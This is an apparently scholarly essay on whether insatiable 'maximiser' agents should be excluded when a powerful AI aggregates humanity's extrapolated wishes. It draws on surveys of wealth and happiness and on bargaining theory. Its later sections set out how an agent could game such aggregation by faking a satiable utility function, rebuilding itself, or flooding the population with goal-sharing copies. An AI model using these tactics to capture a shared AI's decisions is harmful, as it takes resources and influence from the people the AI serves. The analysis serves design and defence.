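Leaving insatiable agents out of the extrapolated population would take away any insatiable humans' say in what a powerful AI does. If every human is satiable, humans lose nothing by it. There is a fair amount of evidence about how much people want for themselves, but much less about how much they want for the world. Claims about what they would want after extrapolation rest mostly on argument.

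### How much money people want

Economics textbooks often say that people have unlimited wants. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, tested this on 7,860 people. Participants imagined their absolutely ideal life and chose one of eight lotteries, with prizes that rose tenfold at each step from $10,000 to $100 billion. Bain (2022), in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*, explains that every lottery offered the same chance of winning, so nobody had to accept worse odds for a larger prize. The top prize would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time.

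Only 8% to 39% of people in each country chose $100 billion, and in 86% of the countries most people chose $10 million or less. Reynolds (2022), in *Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth*, reports that choices peaked between $1 million and $10 million and became less common towards $1 billion, but that a sizeable group chose the full $100 billion. This group included 32% of the Americans in the first of two surveys, but only 8% of the Chinese participants.

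People who chose the top prize aren't necessarily maximisers. The extra money was free, so anyone who preferred more to less, however slightly, should have taken it, even an agent with a bounded utility function such as 1−e^(−x). The choice of $10 million is more informative, because the people who made it turned down billions in free money.

To separate maximisers from everyone else, a study would have to make people give something up for a larger prize. Someone with linear utility would give up a certain $10 million for any chance above one in 10,000 of winning $100 billion. Someone with $100,000 in savings and logarithmic utility would want a chance of at least one in three to make the same trade. The lottery study can't distinguish these two people.

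The economist Richard Easterlin found older evidence for insatiable wants in an American survey that ran from 1975 to 1991. Participants said which of ten goods, such as a second car or a vacation home, they had and which they wanted. Easterlin concluded that people's wants grew as fast as their incomes, so they always wanted about two more goods than they had. In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno (2024) reanalysed the answers of all 11,865 participants, whereas Easterlin had used selected groups. About a third had no unfulfilled wants, and richer people had fewer on average.

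In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Bain says that journal reviewers objected to the reanalysis because ten goods can't include everything people might want. The reviewers are right, since someone who owns all ten may still want a yacht, but their objection counts equally against Easterlin. Bain has a better reply in another part of the survey, where only about half of the participants wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average. Money can buy whatever the list left out.

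### Happiness and the logarithm of income

People may be wrong about what they want, so some researchers measure how they feel instead. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that day-to-day happiness stopped rising at an income of about $75,000 a year. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no such plateau. The study used smartphones to ask 33,391 employed American adults at random moments to rate how they felt on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Across 1.7 million answers, reported well-being rose linearly with the logarithm of household income, and the slope was virtually the same above $80,000 as below it.

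Killingsworth suggests that the earlier study missed the rise because it used yes-or-no questions, and most of the poorest participants already gave the happiest possible answer. Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well‐Being and Income*, had found a similar logarithmic relationship between and within countries. They wrote that if there is a satiation point, "we are yet to reach it".

A logarithm flattens even though it has no ceiling, so this finding may not be evidence that people are insatiable. On Killingsworth's line, households earning $20,000 and $60,000 differ in happiness by as much as those earning $60,000 and $180,000. Each further step of that size requires income to triple again. Ten steps up from $20,000 would take a household to about $1.2 billion a year, and twenty to $70 trillion, more than half of what the world produces in a year.

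The average curve describes individuals poorly. *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), a joint reanalysis of the data by Killingsworth and Kahneman, reports that happiness levelled off only among the least happy 20% of people. Among the happiest people, happiness rose faster with income above $100,000 than below it, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton business school's online journal. The 2021 study also found that happiness rose over four times as steeply with income among people who considered money important as among people who didn't. None of these findings identifies anyone with linear utility.

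Only 1.2% of these participants had household incomes above $500,000, so Killingsworth's *Money and Happiness* (2024) compared a similar sample with two groups of wealthy people. BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024) reports average life satisfaction, on a seven-point scale, of just above 4 for people earning about $15,000, 4.6 for those earning around $100,000, and between 5.5 and 6 for people worth millions or billions. The comparison is rough, because one wealthy group was 49 people from the Forbes list of the richest Americans in 1983 and the other was 2,129 millionaires from 17 countries about three decades later. The comparison also doesn't prove that money made the wealthy people happier, as Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires?* points out.

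Millionaires tend to think they would need much more money to be perfectly happy. *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) uses data on 2,026 people worth at least $1 million, who rated their happiness from 1 to 10. Those who gave a rating of 8 or below and thought more money could help were asked how much they would need to reach 10. The most common answer was ten times their current wealth, followed by five times and then double. The pattern was the same at every level of wealth.

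People with logarithmic utility must multiply their wealth by the same factor for each equal gain in utility, so we would expect their target to keep rising as they get richer, even though this looks like insatiability. The millionaires also seem to have overestimated how much happier more wealth would make them. Average happiness ranged only from 7.72 to 8.03 between the wealth groups, although the richest group had at least five times as much wealth as the poorest.

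If people's utility is logarithmic, the ten-agent example makes the nine satiable people look easier to satisfy than they are. If each of them has utility log(1+x) instead of 1−e^(−x), range normalisation gives them 11.1 units each and the maximiser nothing, whereas before it gave the maximiser 58.6. The Nash solution gives each person 8.7 units and the maximiser 22. Excluding the maximiser from the Nash bargain would raise each person from 49% to 54% of the value of the whole stock, so they would have a stronger reason to want it excluded than in the original example. These people are still satiable, but they can use far more than a palace. With a million units, range normalisation would give each of them about 72,000 units instead of 14.

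### What people want for the world

People also care about things outside their own lives, and their desire for more of these things may never level off. Total utilitarianism, for example, holds that an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains. A second galaxy could support as many new happy lives as the first, so a total utilitarian values the two about equally. Carlsmith compares such a person to a paperclip maximiser.

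In the series *Better Futures*, which includes *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill (2025) calls moral views bounded if they put a ceiling on value and unbounded otherwise. The series concentrates on unbounded views that are linear in resources. These views hold that each large enough parcel of resources adds to the total value regardless of what happens elsewhere.

A ceiling on the value of the whole universe has hardly any practical effect, but a low ceiling on the difference that humanity makes can matter in practice. Someone with such a view might be nearly content with a flourishing civilisation in one solar system. Whether they would be depends on how the view combines good and bad things. Suppose g units of good are worth 1−e^(−g), and each unit of bad subtracts 1. A future with ten units of good and one of bad is then worth slightly less than zero, while a future with five units of good and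 nothing bad is worth about 0.99.

| How the view combines good and bad | Ten good, one bad | Five good, none bad |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the bad first, then apply the ceiling | 0.9999 | 0.993 |
| Apply the ceiling to the good only, then subtract the bad | about 0 | 0.993 |

A person with the first view is satiable. A person with the second needs few resources but can't tolerate even a small amount of bad, however much good comes with it. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives a reason to think many people would lean toward the second view. Making a wonderful society ten times larger doesn't seem to make it ten times better, but having ten times as many beings in agony seems about ten times as bad. Someone who feels this way could be satiable about happiness and insatiable about preventing suffering.

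*No Easy Eutopia*, by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, calls the first view implausible because it implies that if a universe contained vast amounts of good and bad in perfect balance, adding one happy solar system would turn it from no better than extinction into a near-ideal future. But the paper assesses how plausible moral views are, not how many people hold them, and plenty of people may hold views with implausible implications.

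There is little direct evidence about how ordinary people's moral judgements scale to numbers this large. *Beyond Existential Risk* mentions informal polls in which people generally would not accept a 50% risk of death for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. That suggests a ceiling on what they want, but the polls concerned their own lives, and fear of dying could explain the answers. In the lottery study, people who chose $100 billion were more likely than others to say they would use the money for social problems. But most of them would still have spent it on themselves, and they didn't rank helping others any higher among their values.

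People can also believe that a view is correct without wanting what it recommends. A total utilitarian may think that filling every galaxy with happy minds would be best and still think it wrong to take other people's resources to do it. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a linear view of value is compatible with a rule against gambling everything on a tiny chance of a vast reward. Even the total utilitarian's appetite might have limits. If it were possible to create infinite value, a utilitarian might try to maximise the chance of doing so, and would use up the most promising methods first.

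### Weak benevolence and great wealth

Someone who cares only a little about the world could become a maximiser by getting richer. *Beyond Existential Risk* discusses the idea that most people's utility has the form

U = f(x) + g(y)

where x is what they spend on themselves, y is what they spend on moral aims, f flattens and g is roughly linear. As people get richer, another unit spent on themselves eventually adds less than another unit spent on morality, and from then on all further wealth goes to morality.

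Suppose Vera gets 1−e^(−x) utility from x units spent on herself and 0.001 from each unit spent on creating happy minds. With fewer than 6.9 units, she spends everything on herself, and we could easily mistake her for one of the nine. With 100 units, she spends 93 of them on happy minds.

That doesn't yet make her insatiable, because the 93 units provide only 8.5% of her utility, and she could get 91% of it from five units alone. With a million units, however, five units would provide only about 0.1% of her utility. Vera goes from satiable to insatiable as the stock grows, even though her preferences don't change. We can therefore infer little from what people do with present-day incomes about how they would want an AI to use galaxies.

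Weak benevolence also adds up across people who share it. Suppose there are a thousand people like Vera, each with ten units. If each keeps 6.9 units for personal use, together they spend about 3,100 units on happy minds, and each has a utility of about 4.1. If they all spend everything on happy minds, each has a utility of 10, because each of them values all 10,000 units. They would all agree to give up every personal comfort, though none of them would do it alone. Real people would hardly value their own comforts so little, but the example shows how a mild wish shared by billions of people could compete with their strongest personal wants.

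The argument works only if people's moral aims coincide. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that people might instead want endless temples to different gods. Some selfish wants may be insatiable too, since somebody might want to live as long as possible or collect star systems as a hobby. Other wants can be satisfied for any one person but not for a group. A person who wants to be the richest in the world is content once they are, but if two people want this, no amount of resources will satisfy both.

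### One agent or two

Vera could count as one agent with two kinds of wants or as two agents, one satiable and one insatiable. Designers might prefer counting her as two because they could then exclude the insatiable agent and keep the satiable one.

Splitting Vera into two agents without excluding either makes her share much larger. Suppose she replaces the machine in the ten-agent example and the designers use range normalisation. If they count her as one agent, each of the other nine people gets 7.0 units and she gets 37. If they count her two sides separately, each with its own full range, the other nine get 4.6 units each and she gets 58.6. Her slight preference for happy minds now counts for about eleven times as much, although she cares no more about them than before. Under equal shares, the split would give her two shares out of eleven.

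One good reason to count a person once is that almost everyone has several kinds of want, and if each counted as an agent, people with the most kinds of want would have the most influence. Another is that Vera has already settled how much her two sides matter relative to each other, and designers who weighted them separately would overrule her.

The designers could count Vera once and still ignore one of her wants. If they excluded her completely, she would lose her dinners along with her happy minds. If they ignored only her wish for happy minds when dividing the stock, she and the nine others would get ten units each. She could still spend 3.1 of hers on happy minds if people were free to use their shares as they liked. This seems much fairer, but the result would be unpleasant if many people resembled Vera, because the AI would take its aims from their selfish wants and ignore the wish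 they all shared.

### Wants that reflection would correct

Findings that depend on people's mistakes won't carry over to their extrapolated volitions. The millionaires who thought ten times their wealth would make them perfectly happy are an example. If they learned how little difference wealth had made to richer people, some of them would presumably want less of it. They resemble Fred, who asked for the wrong box because he didn't know where the diamond was.

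The share of people who want unlimited money is also likely to change under extrapolation, because how much people want varies a lot with their age and surroundings. In the lottery study, younger people and city dwellers were more likely to choose the top prize, as were people in countries that accept large differences in power. In the survey Easterlin used, more people wanted wealth in the 1990s than in the 1970s. Bain infers that society influences how much people want, and mentions the huge sums that advertisers spend trying to influence it. This evidence doesn't show which way the share would change, because advertising or upbringing can also lead people to want only a modest amount.

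The logarithmic curve should carry over better, since it describes how people feel at different incomes rather than what they believe about money. But it describes people with the bodies they have now, buying what money can buy now. *Beyond Existential Risk* observes that evolution didn't design humans for well-being, so the best possible experiences could be far better than any we know. If those experiences required enormous resources, people who learned about them might want much more for themselves.

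### Whether reflection would make people want everything

Reflection might also turn a vague wish to do good into a demand for everything within reach. Most people would agree that saving two lives is better than saving one, and would be uncomfortable to hear that the second life mattered less because so many other people were already happy. A view with a ceiling implies something like this. It can also make what we ought to do today depend on how well ancient societies or distant aliens lived, which *Beyond Existential Risk* calls absurd. People who thought this through could end up with a linear view, and Vera's mild benevolence would then apply to every reachable star.

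A thoughtful person might instead prefer a ceiling on utility, because linear views recommend wild gambles and agents with unbounded utility can behave like Lin, who paid $50 for a pointless trip. The ceiling would have to be low to make that person satiable, and one reason to accept a low ceiling is the intuition that one flourishing solar system is nearly as good as anything could be. Both views require giving up something that seems obvious, so it would be surprising if everyone who reflected carefully chose the same one.

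People may also understand a moral argument and not care. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical dictator who learns what is good and does something else, or who avoids moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Extrapolation would prevent that avoidance, because it supplies the arguments whether or not anyone asked for them. But it can't give people a motive they entirely lack, so reflection would produce the most new maximisers among people who already care a little about the world, probably most people.

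### A fanatic who thinks it over

In the comments on *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg and a reader debated whether extreme views would disappear with enough reflection. The proposal under discussion would let an AI make only changes that leave nobody worse off than if there were no superintelligence. Cederborg's example was Bob, who thinks an ethical AI must punish heretics. Bob would rather have no powerful AI than let an unethical one decide the fate of the world. The heretics refuse to be punished, so one Bob and one heretic are enough to block every option.

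The reader doubted that an extrapolated Bob would still feel this way. The reader thought that people's moral differences come largely from their experiences, knowledge and reflection, and that extrapolation would remove most of those differences. Heresy might mean nothing to people who all knew the true nature of the universe. Even so, the reader gave only about a 20% chance that such beliefs would not survive.

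Cederborg replied that Bob is making no factual mistake. Many people think that some acts make a person unethical whatever else they do, just as a murderer remains a murderer after a lifetime of good deeds. Bob sees an AI that lets heretics go unpunished this way. Because he doesn't reach this view by weighing costs and benefits, there is no calculation for new information to correct. Some fanatics would change their minds, but the problem remains if even one in a population of billions doesn't.

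Cederborg seems right about values that rest on no factual belief, but the reader makes a good point about heresy, because a religion's idea of a heretic usually depends on claims about the world. A total utilitarian's commitment is at least as hard to dislodge as Bob's. It is simple, it needs no false beliefs, and some people who hold it have spent years thinking about the objections. If one person in a million remained insatiable after extrapolation, there would be about 8,000 such people alive today.

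Designers could try to avoid the problem by choosing an extrapolation method that made everyone satiable. Cederborg warns against doing this to Bob, because a method built to turn him into a safe person would rewrite his values in ways he would find horrific, and could have unforeseen effects on everybody else. The same objection applies to a person who wants as many happy minds as possible. Changing their wishes until they no longer wanted the galaxies would exclude them as surely as leaving them out of the population, but would be harder to notice.

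## Whether a test for insatiability could work

If some people would remain insatiable after extrapolation, designers who want to exclude maximisers need a test that identifies them. The test must treat similar agents similarly, and it must still work when agents know about it and stand to gain by passing it.

### Why a ceiling is the wrong test

The simplest rule would exclude every agent whose utility has no upper limit. Consider a machine whose utility rises by one with each unit of resources up to 10^30 units and then stops rising. This machine would pass the test. But if a unit is a star, there are far too few within reach for the machine ever to get near its limit. It would make the same choice as an unlimited maximiser in every situation it could face, because the two rank all gambles over fewer than 10^30 units identically. Anyone building a maximiser could therefore add such a limit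 to pass the test without changing how the machine behaves.

The rule also excludes some agents that are easy to satisfy, such as those with logarithmic utility, which has no upper bound. If people's happiness follows the logarithm of their income, as the surveys suggest, the rule might exclude a large part of humanity without excluding the machine.

### How quickly value falls off

A better test measures how fast an agent's marginal value falls over the available resources. For example, designers could ask how many of the 100 units would give an agent half the value of the whole stock. Rescaling the agent's utility function doesn't change the answer, so the test doesn't require comparing utilities between agents.

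| Utility function | Units that give half the value of all 100 |
|---|---|
| 1−e^(−x) | 0.7 |
| log(1+x) | 9 |
| 1−e^(−x/10,000) | 49.9 |
| x, with or without a ceiling at 10^30 | 50 |
| All 100 or nothing | 100 |

This puts the agents in a sensible order, but the order depends on the size of the stock. Vera, who cares mostly about her own comfort and slightly about creating happy minds, needs only 0.8 units from a stock of 100 to get half the value. From a stock of a million, she needs about 499,500. The designers would have to know how much the AI could obtain before they could say whether Vera was insatiable.

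The test also can't distinguish greed from need. Suppose a person has an illness whose full treatment takes 80 units. Each unit relieves the symptoms by the same amount, and further units are worthless to them. This person needs 40 units to get half the value, which is nearly as many as the paperclip maximiser needs. Few people would want to exclude somebody for being ill, so the designers would need a second rule about which large demands on resources are acceptable.

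### Either side of the line

Suppose the designers exclude any agent that needs more than 20 units to get half the value it would get from 100. An agent with utility 1−e^(−x/30.4) needs 19.96 units and is included, while an agent with the nearly identical utility 1−e^(−x/30.6) needs 20.07 and is excluded.

The two agents have almost the same preferences. If each had 50 units and could stake them on a gamble for all 100, one would accept when the chance of winning was above 83.8% and the other when it was above 83.7%. Yet if the agent that passes the test joins the nine satiable people and they divide the stock by maximizing the Nash product, it gets about 55 units, while the agent that fails gets nothing.

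The argument from capture, which was the best reason for excluding agents because of what they want, doesn't justify such a sharp difference. Including either agent would leave each of the nine people with about five units and more than 99% of the utility they could ever have. The effect on other people changes gradually as an agent becomes harder to satisfy, with no jump at 20 units.

Some thresholds are easier to defend than one based on how much people want. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar 2026) discusses John Rawls's view that people are equals because they have two capacities, one for a sense of justice and one for forming an idea of a good life. Anyone who has both to a minimum degree has full standing, and further differences in ability don't matter. Rawls expected almost all humans to meet this standard, while a threshold on wants might exclude many of them. An insatiable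 person can have both capacities in full, so Rawls's view would give no reason to exclude that person.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also object to testing people's inner states to decide whether they count. They argue against requiring sentience, and think a test for it would insult the people who took it even if almost everybody passed. The same objection seems to apply to a test of how much somebody wants. A defender of CEV could reply that the AI already has to examine everyone's wishes, but it does so to learn how to act on them, whereas this test would decide whether a person's wishes mattered at all.

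### A weight that declines gradually

The designers could avoid a sharp line by giving agents less weight the harder they are to satisfy. One method is the weighted Nash rule, which raises each agent's gain to a power and then multiplies the results together. A larger power gives an agent more influence. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, explains that such rules meet all of Nash's conditions except equal treatment of agents in identical positions.

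The table shows how many of the 100 units the maximiser gets if each of the nine people has a weight of 1.

| Maximiser's weight | Weighted Nash rule | Weighted sum after range normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| 1/2 | 57.3 | 52.3 |
| 1/10 | 45.0 | 37.8 |
| 1/100 | 28.4 | 17.1 |

Even a large discount leaves the maximiser with considerable influence. If weight falls steeply enough that similar agents receive very different weights, the discount becomes another sharp cutoff.

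A sliding weight also makes the group's choices inconsistent. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the AI obtains 100 units or a million. Vera's weight is 1 if the stock is small and 0.1 if it is large, since the larger stock makes her insatiable. One plan gives her ten extra units for happy minds if the stock is small, and another gives her twenty if it is large. Neither plan takes anything from anyone else.

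Vera prefers the second plan, because each extra unit is worth the same to her and she has an equal chance of either stock. But after weighting, the ten units count as ten and the twenty count as only two, so the AI chooses the first plan. That choice violates the Pareto premise in Harsanyi's theorem, because Vera prefers the other plan and nobody else minds which one is chosen.

The designers could prevent this by setting Vera's weight once, before the toss. But a weight of 1 would ignore her insatiability if the stock turned out to be large, and a weight of 0.1 would penalise her for it if the stock turned out to be small and she was as easy to satisfy as most people.

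### Who gains by misrepresenting their wants

If the designers exclude insatiable agents, a maximiser has a strong reason to pose as a satiable one. It does best by claiming a function that only just counts as satiable. If it claims 1−e^(−x/30.4), it gets the 55 units that the Nash rule would give an agent with that function. An honest maximiser would have received 62.6 units without the exclusion, so a successful lie reduces the maximiser's loss from 62.6 units to about eight.

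Other rules reward the opposite lie, in which an agent claims to be harder to satisfy than it is. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, for example, gives more resources to agents who are harder to satisfy. Suppose Omar, one of the nine, claims to value resources as the maximiser does. His share rises from 1.8 units to 47, and his real utility rises from 0.84 to 1. The utility of each of the other eight people falls from 0.84 to 0.47. Under the Nash solution, the same lie raises Omar's share from 4.15 units to 35.6, but his utility was already 0.98, so he has less reason to lie.

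Kıbrıs illustrates this with a country negotiating to join the European Union. The country wants a high tariff on European goods, and the Union wants a low one. Suppose each rise in the tariff is worth less to the country than the last, while the Union loses the same amount from each rise. The Nash solution is then a tariff of one third of the maximum. If the country pretends that every rise is worth the same, the tariff goes up to one half. If the Union's utility is curved too, the same lie raises the tariff from one half to about two thirds.

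The outcome is less alarming if everyone lies about their utility function. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, reports earlier results about bargainers whose rankings are public but whose utility curves are not. Under the Nash solution, each bargainer does best by declaring the least curved utility function that fits their ranking, whatever the others declare. If they are dividing a single good, each then gets an equal share.

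In the ten-agent example, everyone would claim to have the utility function x, and each would get ten units. The nine people would be slightly better off than if everybody had been honest. The maximiser, which had nothing to exaggerate, would see its share fall from 62.6 units to ten. The designers could have got the same result by dividing the units equally without asking anyone for a utility function.

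An AI that could read extrapolated volitions directly would not have to rely on what agents declared. But the agents, or whoever controls them, could still change the volitions themselves. An owner could rebuild a maximiser so that it really had the function 1−e^(−x/30.4), or build a satiable agent that cared about almost nothing except the maximiser's success.

### Changing the population before the AI reads it

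Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, examines how people could bias an AI that follows the combined values of a society. They can interfere with whose values count, how the AI learns those values, or how it combines them. They can do some of this while designing the system and some afterwards, by changing the society.

In one example, a country invests in AI while its rival invests in weapons. The first country builds an advanced AI that will follow the values of all living humans. The rival then kills everyone in the first country, and the AI correctly follows its rule by adopting the values of the survivors. Baum thinks a state might consider such an attack if the AI were powerful enough, and might misjudge the consequences for itself, as countries did when they considered nuclear war before anyone had discovered nuclear winter.

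Less violent methods include forcing people to assimilate, discouraging them from voting, and adopting policies that raise one group's birth rate or lower another's. Past violence also matters, because Indigenous peoples tend to place more value on nonhumans and future generations, and an AI that counted everyone alive today would give those values less weight than if there had been no genocide.

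Designers could also exclude people's values in less obvious ways. Baum points out that there are several defensible ways to decide who counts, and a designer can choose between them for a bad reason. A threshold for insatiability makes this easy. A limit of 15 units is about as reasonable as one of 25, so a designer who knew roughly what other people wanted could work out whose values each limit would remove and choose accordingly.

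Designers can't use the population's own values to decide which of these manipulations are wrong, because a manipulation may already have changed those values. Baum therefore argues that designers need a separate ethical standard, or should give the AI aims that don't depend entirely on what the population values. One suggestion is for the AI mainly to maximise the total quality of experience, and to follow society's values where doing so lowers that total only slightly. That would limit the damage from manipulation, but it would bring back the problem of super-beneficiaries.

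### Ninety copies

Baum notes that if AI systems count as members of the population, someone could dominate the result by copying software onto new hardware. This method suits a maximiser particularly well. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out that copying an AI whose goals aren't about itself produces a population with identical motives. For example, every copy of a paperclip maximiser wants paperclips to exist, whoever makes them.

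Suppose the designers use the Nash product and count each of 90 copies as a bargainer. Every copy's utility is y, the total number of units that go towards paperclips, so the rule chooses the division with the highest value of

(1−e^(−x))^9 × y^90

where x is each satiable person's share. The product is highest when y = 90 × (e^x − 1). Since 9x + y = 100, each person gets about 0.71 units and the copies get about 94. Each person's utility falls from 0.98 to 0.51. With 900 copies, it would fall to 0.10.

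The copies have the same effect as a single maximiser with a weight of 90. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, proved more generally that replicating two bargainers under the ordinary Nash rule produces exactly the weighted Nash rules. Designers who gave every bargainer the same weight would therefore let whoever could make the most copies determine the real weights.

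A selfish agent would have no reason to do this. If each copy wanted resources only for itself, the 90 copies would still take 94 units between them, but the original would have just over one unit instead of 62.6.

The damage depends on how the designers combine preferences:

| Rule | Each person's utility with one maximiser | With 90 copies | Units for the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum after range normalisation | 0.99 | 0.10 | 99 |
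| Nash | 0.98 | 0.51 | 94 |
| Equal shares | 0.99995 | 0.64 | 91 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.84 | 0.84 | 84 |

Range normalisation worked very well for the nine other agents when there was one maximiser, but it is the worst of these rules for them when there are 90. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution doesn't change, because it requires every agent to get the same fraction of its maximum, and a unit spent on paperclips raises that fraction for all 90 copies of the maximiser at once.

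A test that examined one mind at a time would keep the copies out if it worked, but it would admit any number of satiable minds. Suppose somebody creates 90 of them, each with the utility function 1−e^(−x), where x is its own share. Under the Nash rule or equal shares, each of the 99 agents would then get 1.01 units and a utility of 0.64. The original nine would lose as much as they would to the copies under equal shares.

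### Protecting the population against copies

The designers could count only agents that existed before a certain date. If they announced a future date, any group with a shared cause would have a reason to make copies before it arrived. A past date would avoid this and is probably the most reliable defence against copying. But it would exclude every child born and every digital mind created since then, and it would not correct for earlier manipulation of the population.

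Another approach is to count agents with the same goal only once. *Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2004) describes a family of rules in which a group of c members has bargaining power proportional to c^α. If α is 0, a group has the same power whatever its size, and if α is 1, its power is proportional to its membership. For the 90 copies, setting α to 0 brings the maximiser back to 62.6 units. Setting it to 1/2 gives the maximiser about 80 units and leaves each person with a utility of 0.89.

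If agents with the same goal counted as one, the maximiser could get around the rule by giving each copy a trivial extra wish, such as a particular serial number on one paperclip. The designers would then have to decide how similar two goals must be to count as the same, which is another arbitrary line. The rule would also be unfair to people who agree. If a billion people wanted above all to save the same forest, together they would have no more influence than one person who wanted to cut it down. Penalising agreement would be odd in CEV, which was supposed to act on what people agree about.

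Designers could instead group copies by their origin. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if humans could duplicate themselves, we would probably change our constitutions to stop people from winning elections with "voting-clones". For example, someone who made duplicates might have to share one vote with them.

*The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) describes a being for which making duplicates share one vote would be unfair. On Tuesday it divides into a thousand duplicates, which merge again on Wednesday. On Thursday it divides again, and 200 of the duplicates then live separate lives. If every duplicate has a full vote, the being can gain votes by dividing whenever there is an election. If they all share one vote, the 200 have almost no representation unless they merge with the others, and for them merging might be like dying. A shared vote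 also wouldn't cover minds that a maximiser designs from scratch, since these aren't copies of anyone.

Giving each copy a fraction of a vote wouldn't help much either. Schwitzgebel considers weighting an AI's vote by the probability that it is a person, say 15%, but objects that this would make the AI a second-class citizen if it really were a person. The fractions also add up, so ninety copies with 15% of a vote each would have as much weight as 13.5 full bargainers and would get 82 units under the Nash rule.

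The remaining option is to limit copying itself. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would surely restrict this, perhaps by setting quotas or making parents put up enough money in advance to meet the child's needs. Similar restrictions on digital minds might therefore be acceptable.

Bostrom and Shulman think that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, we will have to regulate their creation or give up one person, one vote. They also suggest limiting the political power of illegal copies, which would remove much of the reason to make them. They believe that how a mind came into existence shouldn't affect its moral status, but that practical reasons can sometimes justify different legal treatment. The copies would still have less political power because of something their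 maker did. Enforcement would be intrusive, because society would have to be able to monitor every computer that could run such a mind, including private ones.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution needs none of these protections against copies that share a goal, and trivial differences between the copies' wishes would hardly affect it. But it works very badly when maximisers want different things. If each of the 90 agents wanted a different product, so that no unit could serve two of them, the solution would give everyone the same fraction of their maximum, about 1.1%, including the nine people who needed only a few units each. A maximiser would have no reason to create 89 rivals, but a large population might already contain that many.
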